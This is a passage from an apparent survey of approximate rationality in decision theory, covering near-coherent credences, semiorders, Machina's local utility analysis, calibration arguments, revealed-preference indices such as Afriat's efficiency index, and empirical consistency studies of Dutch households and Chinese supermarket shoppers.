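The parts that go into the same new event must not overlap. Ho and Kania ensure this with expander graphs, sparse networks where every small group of nodes has many neighbours. This works if no case belongs to more than about a tenth of the original events. Finding events that meet this condition introduces further errors, so their limit is higher than 10.

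*Approximate modularity* (Gnacik, Guzik and Kania, 2020) showed that the constant can't be below 3, using an example that also works for a raffle. The tickets are in boxes of equal size. The agent's credence that the winning ticket is in a group is 1 if the group contains a whole box and at least one ticket from every other box, and 1/3 for every other non-empty group. Two groups that share no tickets can't both get credence 1, because if one contains a whole box, the other has no ticket from that box. Additivity therefore never fails by more than 1/3.

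An additive function can't come close to these credences if there are many large boxes. It has to give some tickets in each box almost no weight and the average box only a small share of the total. Some group made of one full box and a light ticket from each of the others then gets almost no weight, although the agent is certain of it. As the boxes grow in number and size, the gap between the function and the credences approaches 1, which is three times the error in additivity. With ten boxes of ten tickets, the gap is 0.77.

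An additive function may not be a probability function, because some cases may have negative weights and the total may not be 1. We can repair it by setting the negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. If the additive function was within δ of the agent's credences, the negative weights sum to at least −δ, because no credence is below 0. The remaining weights sum to between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Each repair therefore changes the probability of any event by at most δ. If the original total was too low, removing the negative weights raises it, so less rescaling is needed. Together, the repairs add at most δ to the gap between the function and the agent's credences, so some probability function is within 2Kε of those credences, or about 37ε with the best known K.

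With ε = 0.01, the theorem only guarantees a distance below 0.38, so it is most useful when there are many cases and very small errors. With fewer than 20 cases, adding up the credences in single cases gives a better additive approximation.

The condition on every pair of events also distinguishes two versions of the agent that gives each of 1,000 raffle tickets a 0.002 chance. If the agent overrates every group of tickets except the full set by 0.001, additivity fails by at most 0.002, and its credences are within 0.001 of the probabilities for a fair raffle. If it doubles the chance of every group of up to 500 tickets, it is certain that the winning ticket is in the first half and also certain that it is in the second half, so additivity fails by 1. The agent's credences in single tickets are the same in both cases, so its credences in larger groups are needed to tell whether it is nearly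 coherent.

### When the ordering itself is imperfect

Chambers and Echenique relax independence but assume throughout that preferences are complete and transitive. Their argument relies heavily on these assumptions, since u(p) exists only if the agent can identify one chance of the best prize that is exactly as good as p.

People often can't. Someone who likes coffee with one cube of sugar better than coffee with five may not notice an extra hundredth of a cube. Starting from one cube, each cup then seems as good as the next until the sugar reaches five cubes, so indifference isn't transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, axiomatized preferences of this kind. In a semiorder, no option is better than itself, and two rules replace the transitivity of indifference:

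- If the agent prefers a to b and c to d, it prefers a to d or c to b.
- If the agent prefers a to b and b to c, then for any option d it prefers a to d or d to c.

For a finite set of options, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that these rules hold exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + 1, where 1 is the just noticeable difference. For example, if three options have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, the agent is indifferent between neighbouring options but prefers the last to the first. An infinite set also needs a condition called regularity, as *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) notes. Regularity rules out an endless series of noticeable improvements that never overtakes some fixed option.

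Dalkıran, Dokumacı and Kara (2018), in *Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation*, extended this to lotteries, a problem Peter Fishburn listed as open in 1968. They give axioms under which the agent prefers p to q exactly when the expected utility of p is higher by more than a fixed threshold. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.05, the agent always picks an option whose expected utility is within 0.05 of the best available. Such an agent is close to maximizing expected utility in a precise sense, but it must still satisfy the new axioms exactly.

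It also can't simply be combined with Theorem 1. With a threshold of 0.05, an agent finds a lottery with an expected utility of 0.6 as good as any chance of the best prize from 0.55 to 0.65. If it repeatedly swaps one lottery for another it finds equally good, it could lose up to 0.05 in expected utility each time, or 0.5 after ten swaps, without noticing.

Gilboa and Lapson argue in *Aggregation of Semi-Orders* that a transitive ranking is not a successful approximation of a semiorder. A semiorder's utility function is almost unique, because we can measure the distance between two options by counting the noticeable steps between them, which an ordinary ranking doesn't let us do. This is a good reason to keep the thresholds when estimating utilities. But ignoring a small threshold does little harm when predicting choices, since it matters only for options that the agent can hardly tell apart.

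Without completeness, a set of utility functions can take the place of a single one. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) gives conditions under which an agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility. Leonetti shows that this characterization holds for countably many outcomes but fails for uncountably many. If the functions are all within δ of each other on a common scale, any one of them describes the agent to within δ. But the axioms don't require the functions to be close. For example, an agent that can't compare money with leisure might need one function that values only money and another that values only leisure.

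Cycles of strict preference are harder, because even a semiorder rules them out. Fishburn (1988) discusses choice with cyclic preferences, and his theory replaces utility with a function s(p, q), the strength of the agent's preference for p over q. Swapping the lotteries reverses its sign, and for each lottery it averages over the prizes. Suppose that for any three prizes a, b and c, the sum s(a, b) + s(b, c) + s(c, a) is within ε of zero, as it would be exactly if strengths were differences in utility. Pick any prize z and let v(p) = s(p, z), which is an expected-utility function. The difference between s(p, q) and v(p) − v(q) is

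s(p, q) + s(q, z) + s(z, p)

which is an average of such sums over the prizes, so it is at most ε in size. In this special case, preferences that are almost transitive do lie near expected utility.

For example, suppose a shopper prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, each with a strength of 0.01. The strengths around the cycle sum to 0.03, and a utility function that treats the three fruits as equal is off by only 0.01 on each pair. If each strength is 0.5, the sum is 1.5, and every utility function is off by at least 0.5 on some pair.

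This argument assumes that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries and that the strengths average exactly over prizes, which is itself a form of independence. None of these theorems covers an agent that slightly violates transitivity, completeness and independence all at once, as real people probably do.

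## Smooth preferences that look like expected utility for small changes

The theorems of Chambers and Echenique require a limit on how badly an agent violates independence anywhere. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, set no such limit. He kept completeness and transitivity but replaced independence with the assumption that preferences are smooth, which roughly means that a small change in probabilities has an effect nearly proportional to its size. Such an agent ranks small changes from any given lottery almost exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would, but the utility function may vary with the starting lottery.

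### The local utility function

Let V(F) be the value the agent gives to lottery F, where F(x) is the chance of winning x or less. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, writes the smoothness condition as

V(F) − V(F₀) = ∫ U(x; F₀)[dF(x) − dF₀(x)] + o(‖F − F₀‖)

- The left-hand side is the change in value when the agent swaps the starting lottery F₀ for F.
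- U(x; F₀) is the local utility of prize x at F₀. The integral is the expected local utility of F minus that of F₀.
- ‖F − F₀‖ is the distance between the lotteries, measured by the area between the graphs of F and F₀.
- The last term is an error that shrinks faster than this distance, so for small changes it is negligible compared with the distance.

With finitely many prizes, the local utility of a prize is the partial derivative of V with respect to that prize's probability. The formula is the usual linear approximation of a smooth function, and a linear function of the probabilities is an expected utility.

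### Mean and variance

Suppose an agent values a lottery at its mean minus k times its variance. The variance is the average of x² minus the square of the mean, so at a lottery with mean m the derivative is

U(x) = x − kx² + 2kmx

The squared mean is the only term that is not linear in the probabilities. If the mean moves from m to m*, the approximation replaces k(m*² − m²) with 2km(m* − m), which leaves an error of exactly k(m* − m)².

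Let k be 0.005 per dollar, and start with a 50% chance of $100. The mean is $50, the variance is 2,500 and the value is $37.50. The local utility of $100 is 100 higher than that of $0, so each extra percentage point should be worth $1. The table compares this prediction with the actual change in value:

| New chance of $100 | Change in value | Change in expected local utility | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
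| 52% | $2.02 | $2.00 | $0.02 |
| 60% | $10.50 | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| 100% | $62.50 | $50.00 | $12.50 |

The error is 1% of the smallest change and 20% of the largest. The ranking isn't exact even for tiny changes, because the agent strictly prefers the new lottery when a change raises the mean but leaves expected local utility the same.

### What carries over from local to global

To get the exact value of a large change, we can break it into many small ones and use the local utility at each step. When the chance of $100 is p, the local utilities of $100 and $0 differ by 50 + 100p. This difference rises from 100 to 150 as p goes from 0.5 to 1, with an average of 125. Multiplying that average by the 0.5 increase in probability gives the exact value, $62.50.

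The same method shows which properties carry over from the local utilities to the agent's preferences as a whole. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a lottery towards its extremes without changing the mean. If every local utility function is concave, each small step towards a spread leaves the agent no better off, and so does the whole spread. Machina also proved the converse, so a smooth agent never prefers such a spread to the original lottery if and only if all its local utilities are concave.

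Similarly, one lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every amount. A smooth agent always respects dominance if and only if all its local utilities are increasing. The mean-variance agent's local utility has slope 1 − 2k(x − m), which is negative for prizes more than $100 above the mean. This agent would turn down a free 1% chance of $300, because the $3 mean is less than the variance penalty of $4.46. If no prize exceeds $100, the agent always respects dominance.

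Independence doesn't carry over, because it requires all the local utilities to be the same function, apart from scale and zero point. The mean-variance agent is indifferent between $50 for sure and a 61.8% chance of $100. If we halve both chances, it values the 50% chance of $50 at $21.88 and the 30.9% chance of $100 at $20.23.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015), in *Stochastic Dominance Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, define the expected-utility core as the set of comparisons that never reverse when the agent mixes both lotteries with any third lottery in the same proportion. They show that for smooth preferences, F ranks at least as high as G in the core exactly when F's expected utility is at least as high as G's under every local utility. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (2024) includes a version of this theorem for prizes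 that need not be money.

With prizes from $0 to $100, the mean-variance agent's local utilities range from x − 0.005x², when the mean is 0, to 2x − 0.005x², when it is 100. A comparison is in the core if these two functions rank the options the same way. Both give $50 for sure a higher expected utility than a chance of $100 when that chance is below 58.3%, and a lower one when it is above 75%. Between those limits, the agent's choice can depend on what the two options are mixed with. The width of this interval also indicates how far the agent is from obeying independence.

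### Fanning out

The mean-variance agent becomes less averse to risk as its lottery improves, because a higher mean makes the local utility less curved relative to its slope. This change in risk aversion can't produce the Allais pattern, in which an agent prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000 but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The first preference requires k above 0.000078, and the second requires k below 0.000057.

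Machina therefore proposed the opposite, which he called Hypothesis II. If F* stochastically dominates F, then for every x

−U″(x; F*)/U′(x; F*) ≥ −U″(x; F)/U′(x; F)

This ratio is the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion, so the agent is more risk averse around better lotteries. A more concave local utility puts $3,000 closer to $4,000 and further from $0 in value. The agent can therefore choose the sure $3,000 when it is likely to win something, and the smaller chance of $4,000 when it will probably win nothing.

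The name "fanning out" comes from a diagram with the chance of the worst prize on the horizontal axis and the chance of the best on the vertical. An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Under expected utility, these curves are parallel straight lines, and steeper lines mean more risk aversion. In both Allais choices, the line from the safer option to the riskier one has a slope of 4. Under Hypothesis II, the slope of the curves can be above 4 near the sure $3,000, at the lower left, and below 4 near the 25% chance, at the lower right.

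Hypothesis II also explains why different methods of measuring a person's utility give different answers. One method finds the sure amount c that the person thinks is as good as a 50% chance of the top prize, then the sure amount that is as good as a 50% chance of c, and assigns this second amount a utility of 0.25. Another finds the sure amount that is as good as a 25% chance of the top prize, and also assigns it a utility of 0.25. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. But people who show the Allais pattern tend to prefer the 25% chance of the top prize to the 50% chance of c, so the second method finds a larger amount.

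Machina cites a 1974 experiment by Uday Karmarkar in which three of four subjects had utility curves that rose steadily with the probability used to measure them. In a later study by McCord and de Neufville, most subjects showed the effect when the probability fell from 50% to 25%, but raising it to 75% had no effect on average.

The hypothesis also applies when someone can accept a larger loss in return for a smaller chance of losing. Under expected utility, the reduction in probability that compensates for one more dollar of loss is ten times as large at a 1% risk as at a 0.1% risk. Under Hypothesis II, it is at most ten times as large.

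*Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) calls the evidence for Hypothesis II "inconclusive". Some experiments suggest that indifference curves become flatter near the best prize as well as near the worst. But in one of them, most subjects' choices were consistent with expected utility, and only a small minority violated the hypothesis. Fanning out explains the Allais choices well, but the evidence doesn't establish it for all lotteries.

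### A smooth agent far from every expected utility

An agent's preferences can be smooth even if no single expected-utility function comes close to all the values she assigns to lotteries. Suppose a traveller could win a dream trip, a trip to one of 100 ordinary destinations, or nothing. She hates not knowing where she will go, so she values a lottery at the chance of the dream trip plus half the sum of the squared chances of the ordinary destinations. A certain trip to Rome, one of the ordinary destinations, is then worth 0.5, the same as a 50% chance of the dream trip.

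Her preferences are smooth everywhere. The local utility of an ordinary destination is its current probability, so if she is certain to go to Rome, the local utility of Rome is 1 and that of Paris is 0. Using these local utilities, we would estimate that moving 1% of the probability from Rome to Paris makes her worse off by 0.01. The exact loss is 0.0099.

But if all 100 destinations are equally likely, the lottery is worth only 0.005 to her. An expected-utility function within δ of her values must assign every destination at least 0.5 − δ, so it assigns this lottery at least 0.5 − δ too. It must also assign the lottery at most 0.005 + δ, so δ must be at least 0.2475, about a quarter of the scale.

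An agent's preferences can also be close to expected utility without being smooth. Suppose we add 0.001 times the absolute difference between the chance of Paris and one half to an expected-utility function. The values change by at most 0.0005, but the new function has a kink where the chance is one half, so no local utility exists there. Being close to expected utility everywhere limits the error for every lottery, while smoothness ensures accuracy only for small changes from the agent's starting lottery, which we have to know.

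### When preferences are not smooth

Some popular theories, such as rank-dependent utility, fail Machina's smoothness condition. In rank-dependent utility, the weight on a prize depends on how it ranks among the others. Suppose an agent values a two-prize lottery at the lower prize plus p² times the difference between the prizes, where p is the chance of the higher prize. An even chance of $49 or $51 is then worth $49.50, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents to swap it for a sure $50.

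At $50 for sure, this agent's local utility has a slope of 2 below $50 and 0 above it, so the gamble's expected local utility is $1 lower than that of the sure $50. This is twice the true loss. If the prizes are only a cent above and below $50, the true loss is half a cent and the predicted loss is one cent. The relative error doesn't shrink as the lotteries get closer together.

Making the gamble less likely does make the prediction more accurate. If the agent has a 99% chance of $50 and a 1% chance of the original gamble, the actual loss is 0.995 cents and the predicted loss is 1 cent. This weaker kind of smoothness, called Gateaux differentiability, only requires the error to vanish as the agent shifts less and less probability towards a fixed lottery.

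In *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities* (1987), Chew, Karni and Safra used it to extend the local method to rank-dependent utility. They proved that one agent is more risk averse than another exactly when its utility function and its weighting of cumulative probabilities are both concave transforms of the other's. The kinks remain, however. Machina (2000) distinguishes two types of payoff kink, one of which his original smoothness condition rules out but rank-dependent utility makes unavoidable.

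Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues need only the weaker form of smoothness for their theorem on the core, and some of their results need no smoothness at all. If preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and the prizes lie in a bounded range, some set of utility functions represents the core. The agent dislikes all mean-preserving spreads exactly when every function in the set is concave. Smoothness makes such a set easier to find, because we can calculate it from derivatives.

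They also apply the local method to prospect theory with smooth probability weights. Suppose an agent prefers more money, dislikes spreads, and would rather take on extra risk when it is doing well than when it is doing badly. If its preferences have the prospect-theory form and allow for both gains and losses, they must satisfy expected utility exactly. Conditions on the local utilities therefore sometimes force the whole preference relation to satisfy independence.

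### Small bets and large ones

Smooth preferences also have a problem that the economist Matthew Rabin described for expected utility in 2000. Suppose a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every wealth level below $300,000. At $290,000, this agent must also turn down an even chance of winning $12 million or losing $2,000. Each refusal of the small bet implies that the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 100/110 of its previous level over $210 of wealth. Over $30,000, it falls to at most about a millionth.

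One reply is that no reasonable expected-utility maximizer would turn down the small bet over such a wide range of wealth. Safra and Segal show that turning it down over a range of only $30,000 has absurd consequences. At the top of this range, the agent also turns down a bet that wins $1 million with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise loses $30,000.

They then extend the argument to smooth agents that dislike mean-preserving spreads. One theorem assumes that the agent satisfies Hypothesis II and never finds a mixture worse than both of the lotteries in it. If the agent turns down the small bet at some wealth level, the bet must lower expected utility under a local utility near that level. Under Hypothesis II, the local utility at a higher sure wealth is at least as concave, so the bet lowers expected utility there too. Applying this to every wealth level in the range gives one local utility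 function with the same collapse in the value of money. The agent then turns down nearly the same million-dollar bet, with each payoff at most $110 lower. A similar result holds under the opposite of Hypothesis II, which reverses the direction of fanning.

Preferences with kinks can avoid this version of the problem. The rank-dependent agent with the p² weight turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning less than $300, but it accepts an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $7,000. Safra and Segal note that for theories with kinks, a calibration argument has to start from small bets that the agent rejects when it already faces other risks.

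*Small- and large-stakes risk aversion* (2006) contends that such arguments either have no general implication for expected utility or are a problem for every theory that applies a concave function to positive money payoffs. In any case, the arguments of Rabin and of Safra and Segal apply only to agents that reject the small bet across a whole range of wealth. If an agent rejects it only at its present wealth, these arguments imply very little about its choices over large sums.

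## How far choices under a budget depart from any utility function

Revealed preference theory tests whether any utility function could explain a finite list of choices, such as a few dozen purchases made at known prices.

### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans. In the first week rice costs $1 a kilo and beans $2, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. She spends $10 each week, but the other week's bundle would have cost only $8. Her first purchase suggests that she prefers the first bundle to the second, and her second purchase suggests the opposite.

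Let xᵢ be the bundle the shopper bought on occasion i, and let pᵢ·xⱼ be the cost of bundle xⱼ at that occasion's prices. Bundle xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if xⱼ cost no more than xᵢ when the shopper bought xᵢ, so that pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ. The preference is strict if xⱼ cost less. Bundle xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ if a chain of direct preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then xⱼ is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to xᵢ.

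Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase a best affordable choice. The function has to be increasing because a constant one would fit any data.

To find such a function, we look for a utility uᵢ for each bundle and a positive value λᵢ for an extra dollar on each occasion, such that for every i and j

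uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ)

If these numbers exist, let U(x) be the smallest value of uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ) over all occasions i. The inequalities make U(xᵢ) equal to uᵢ, and no bundle affordable on occasion i has a higher utility. The harder part of Afriat's proof shows that GARP guarantees the numbers exist. No such numbers exist for the shopper, because the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, which would make each bundle worse than the other.

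### Six indices

Researchers have proposed several ways to grade a violation of GARP:

- Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, multiplies every budget by the same number e before checking which bundles were affordable. The index is the largest e that removes all violations. For the shopper it is 0.8, since with $8 to spend neither bundle is strictly cheaper than the budget.
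- Varian's index allows a different cut for each budget. Cutting one of the shopper's budgets to just under $8 is enough, so the average cut is 10%. Some researchers report the lowest efficiency of any single purchase instead, which is 0.8 here.
- The money pump index comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. A trader could buy each bundle for $8 in the week when it is cheap and sell it to the shopper for $10 in the week when she chose it. The $4 profit is 0.2 of the $20 she spends. If there are several cycles, the index is usually the mean or median over all of them.
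- The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of purchases that satisfy GARP together. Here it is one out of two, so we must drop one.
- Mark Dean and Daniel Martin's minimum cost index removes individual revealed preferences until no cycle is left. Removing one costs the difference in price between the two bundles, which is $2 here. Dividing by total spending gives 0.1.
- Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester's swaps index counts the available options that a preference ranking places above the chosen ones, and uses the ranking with the lowest count. If we consider only the shopper's two bundles, the count is 1 whichever she ranks higher. For a whole budget, the size of the region of better bundles replaces the count.

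The swaps index can distinguish mistakes that the Houtman–Maks index counts equally. Suppose someone's choices between pairs of teas perfectly fit a ranking of ten teas, but she picks the second best from the full set of ten. Her swaps index is one swap, and her Houtman–Maks index is one dropped choice. If she picks the worst tea instead, the swaps index rises to 9, while the Houtman–Maks index is still 1.

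The efficiency index has the clearest meaning. A score of 0.8 implies that under some utility function, nothing that cost less than 80% of a budget was better than what the person bought. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) therefore interprets one minus the index as the largest share of each budget that inconsistent choices waste. According to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), this index is by far the most widely used.

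### When the indices disagree

Suppose Erin and Felix each make ten purchases of $10, in five pairs. Prices halve after each pair, so neither can afford a later pair's bundles at earlier prices, and conflicts arise only within pairs. Erin has a small conflict in every pair, because she buys each bundle for $10 when the other costs $9.50. Felix has only one conflict, the same as the shopper's.

| Index | Erin | Felix | More consistent |
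|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency | 0.95 | 0.8 | Erin |
| Mean money pump | 0.05 | 0.2 | Erin |
| Purchases to drop (Houtman–Maks) | 5 | 1 | Felix |
| Average budget cut (Varian) | 2.5% | 2% | Felix |
| Minimum cost | 2.5% | 2% | Felix |

Afriat's index reflects only the worst conflict, so Felix would score 0.8 even if he had Erin's small conflicts in his other four pairs. Those extra mistakes would improve his mean money pump from 0.2 to 0.08. The minimum cost index and Varian's average are better for grading someone's choices as a whole. They agree in this example but can differ, because one cut to a budget may resolve several conflicts, while the minimum cost index adds a separate amount for each preference removed.

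Exact ties cause a different disagreement. Suppose that in the second week the shopper buys 4 kilos of rice and 3 of beans for $11. That bundle would have cost exactly $10 in the first week, and her first bundle would have cost $8 in the second. Her purchases violate GARP, but any cut in the first budget removes the violation. The efficiency index can therefore equal 1 when GARP fails, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out. The money pump index here is 3/21, or 0.14.

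If she had bought a gram more rice in the second week, that bundle would have been just over her budget in the first, and the money pump would fall from 0.14 to zero. So no index can detect every violation of GARP and also change smoothly with the data. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) classifies Houtman–Maks as accurate but discontinuous, and the Afriat, Varian and swaps indices as "essentially accurate". Researchers usually measure prices and quantities with some error, so missing an exact tie seems less harmful than a jump in the index.

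### Computing the indices

Afriat's index is easy to compute because it must be either 1 or one of the ratios of pᵢ·xⱼ to pᵢ·xᵢ. With 25 purchases, there are at most 601 candidates, and checking GARP for each is quick.

The mean money pump is NP-hard to compute exactly, although the largest and smallest money pumps are easy to find. With 25 purchases, there are about 1.2 trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the mean by sampling. Each random ordering of 25 purchases supplies 576 cycles, and Kader gives less weight to cycles that appear in more of the orderings. For the 396 households that violated GARP in the data of Echenique, Lee and Shum, the calculation took seconds, and the results were close to those from cycles of at most four purchases.

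The Houtman–Maks, Varian and minimum cost indices are also hard to compute in the worst case, but Kader notes that integer programming usually computes them quickly. Computing the swaps index requires a search over rankings of the options, and ten options have about 3.6 million rankings.

### Whether random choices would pass

A high score is weak evidence of utility maximization if almost any choices would have scored as high. For example, if a shopper's income rises while prices stay the same, the smaller budget lies entirely inside the larger one, so purchases that use up both budgets cannot violate GARP.

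The shopper's two budgets cross, but they are a weak test. A violation occurs only if she chooses from the third of each budget line that lies inside the other budget. Someone who picked a random point on each line would do this with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so about 89% of random choosers would pass.

Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate random choosers on the budgets their subjects faced. The power of the test is the share of these choosers who violate GARP. Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success subtracts the share of all possible choices that a theory allows from the share of actual choices that fit it, so a theory that allows every choice scores zero. If 95% of real shoppers passed the two-budget test, GARP's predictive success would be only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06.

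A newer permutation test keeps the budgets fixed and randomly reassigns each person's spending shares among them. A person counts as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions have a higher efficiency index than the person's actual choices. This is more demanding than a comparison with random shares spread evenly from 0 to 100%, because real people's shares are rarely spread that way.

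### A Dutch household panel

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, subjects divided points between two accounts at a randomly chosen exchange rate. The computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. One round, chosen at random, determined the payment, at 25 euro cents a point. (Researchers have since scored language models in a similar way, as in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023).)

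The average efficiency index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated random choosers. No simulated chooser satisfied GARP, while 22.8% of the real subjects did, which gives a predictive success of 0.228. On average, 22.4 of a subject's 25 choices were consistent with one another. So most people's choices were far from random, but fewer than half of the subjects reached Varian's suggested efficiency threshold of 0.95.

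The index was 3.3 percentage points lower for low-income subjects than for high-income ones, and 5.1 points lower for the oldest group than for the youngest. Choi and colleagues also tested whether a household's wealth could be predicted from the index score of the person who managed its finances. Among 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family structure. Estimates from other specifications ranged from 15% to 19%. Adding past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan hardly changed the estimate.

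The result depends somewhat on the index. In Choi and colleagues' online appendix, the Houtman–Maks index also predicts wealth at the 5% significance level, but Varian's index does so only at the 10% level. Even with the controls, having more money might make people more consistent, for instance because they have fewer worries while answering.

A perfect score doesn't imply good decisions either. Someone who always puts every point in the blue account satisfies GARP, even though the red account offers the same chance of a larger prize whenever blue is more expensive. Choi and colleagues tested for this by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, to each subject's data. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. But this stricter score didn't help predict wealth once they had included the original one.

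### Supermarket purchases

Supermarket records follow the same household through many price changes, whereas surveys that interview different households each time require researchers to match or combine people who seem similar. Echenique, Lee and Shum found many violations of GARP in a panel of food purchases, but the money pumps were mostly small and the average efficiency index was 0.976. Allowing for errors in the data, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational.

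Small money pumps and failures to reject rationality can both be weak evidence that shoppers are rational. If no price changes by more than 5% between two purchases, a cycle between those two can yield a money pump of at most about 5% of spending, however erratic the shopper is. A test may also fail to reject rationality only because the data are noisy.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared experimental choices with supermarket purchases made by the same people. They recruited 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and gave each of them 22 choices like those in the Dutch experiment. They also had 24 months of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, and treated each month's purchases as one choice.

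The average efficiency index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but people's scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. The Houtman–Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices were also uncorrelated between settings. Within each setting the four indices largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.81, so a person's relative consistency depended far more on the setting than on the index used.

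By the permutation test, 77% of these people were approximate utility maximizers in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket, even though average efficiency was about the same. This may be partly because tastes change over the year. Chen and colleagues found that the customers' preferences in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, when they bought relatively less of the vegetables. Someone whose tastes vary with the season could choose sensibly every month and still violate GARP over the year.

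Another reason may be how they measured prices. A month's "price of meat" is the average price of the meat a customer bought, so it rises when the customer switches from mince to steak. However, using the same monthly prices for all customers gave similar correlations.

The study also offers little evidence for the social differences found in the Dutch data. Customers with high family incomes scored 1.2 percentage points higher in the experiment than those with low incomes, and the most educated scored 0.4 points higher than the least educated, but neither difference was statistically significant.

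Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills instead of one. In a second experiment with 302 customers, scores for dividing money between risky accounts correlated at 0.41 with scores for sharing money with a stranger and at 0.31 with scores for buying food. Supermarket scores from different pairs of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19, so a customer's score in one period hardly predicts their score in another.

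Such noisy scores would have a low correlation even if they measured the same ability. If the reliability is 0.15 for the supermarket score and 0.4 for the experimental one, the highest correlation we could expect is √(0.15 × 0.4), or about 0.24. With 1,055 people, a correlation of 0.06 would have been statistically significant. The result therefore counts against a single general ability, but the supermarket score is too unreliable to be a good measure of any individual's consistency.

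## How far choices under risk depart from expected utility

A person's choices can satisfy GARP, and so fit some utility function, without fitting expected utility. Suppose Grace spends tokens on bets about a fair coin. A heads dollar pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and a tails dollar pays $1 if it lands tails. She makes two choices:

| | Price of a heads dollar | Price of a tails dollar | Heads dollars bought | Tails dollars bought | Tokens spent |
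|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 | 2 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Second choice | 1 | 4 | 25 | 15 | 85 |

Her second bundle would have cost 55 tokens at the first prices, and she had only 50. Her choices therefore satisfy GARP, and her efficiency index is 1. But when the price of tails dollars doubled, she bought more of them and fewer heads dollars, which no risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would do.

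The efficiency index measures violations by how much budgets must shrink to remove them, and it registers none here. Echenique, Imai and Saito instead measure how much relative prices, or the person's beliefs or marginal utilities, would have to change for the choices to fit expected utility.

### The condition on prices

Suppose a risk-averse person maximizes expected utility and buys some of each kind of dollar. Then in every choice, and for each state s (heads or tails),

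μₛu′(xₛ) = λpₛ

where μₛ is the probability of the state, u′(xₛ) is the marginal utility of the amount bought, pₛ is the price and λ is the value of an extra token. For a fair coin, the ratio of the two marginal utilities must equal the ratio of the two prices. Grace's first choice therefore requires u′(30)/u′(10) = 1/2, and her second requires u′(25)/u′(15) = 1/4.

Risk aversion means that marginal utility never rises with the amount, so u′(30) is at most u′(25), and u′(10) is at least u′(15). The first ratio therefore can't be larger than the second, but the first is 1/2 and the second is 1/4.

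We can express the same conflict as a product of price ratios. Grace bought more heads dollars in the first choice and more tails dollars in the second, so we put those two prices on top:

(1/1) × (4/2) = 2

For a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer, this product is at most 1. The λs cancel because each choice contributes one price to the numerator and one to the denominator. The probabilities cancel too, so a belief that the coin was biased couldn't explain a product above 1, as long as Grace held the same belief both times.

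Echenique and Saito proved in 2015 that a person's choices fit risk-averse expected utility if and only if they satisfy a general rule about adjusted prices, which are prices divided by the probabilities of their states. The rule applies to every list of pairs of amounts from the data in which the first amount in each pair is larger and each choice supplies as many first amounts as second amounts. For each pair, the adjusted price of the first amount is divided by that of the second, and the product of these ratios across the list must be at most 1.

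A single pair can violate the rule by itself. With a fair coin, this happens when someone buys more dollars for the side on which each dollar costs more tokens. That choice is dominated, because swapping the two amounts would give the same lottery for fewer tokens.

### Finding e

Echenique and colleagues relax the condition by adding an error term ε that can differ between choices and between states:

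μₛεₛu′(xₛ) = λpₛ

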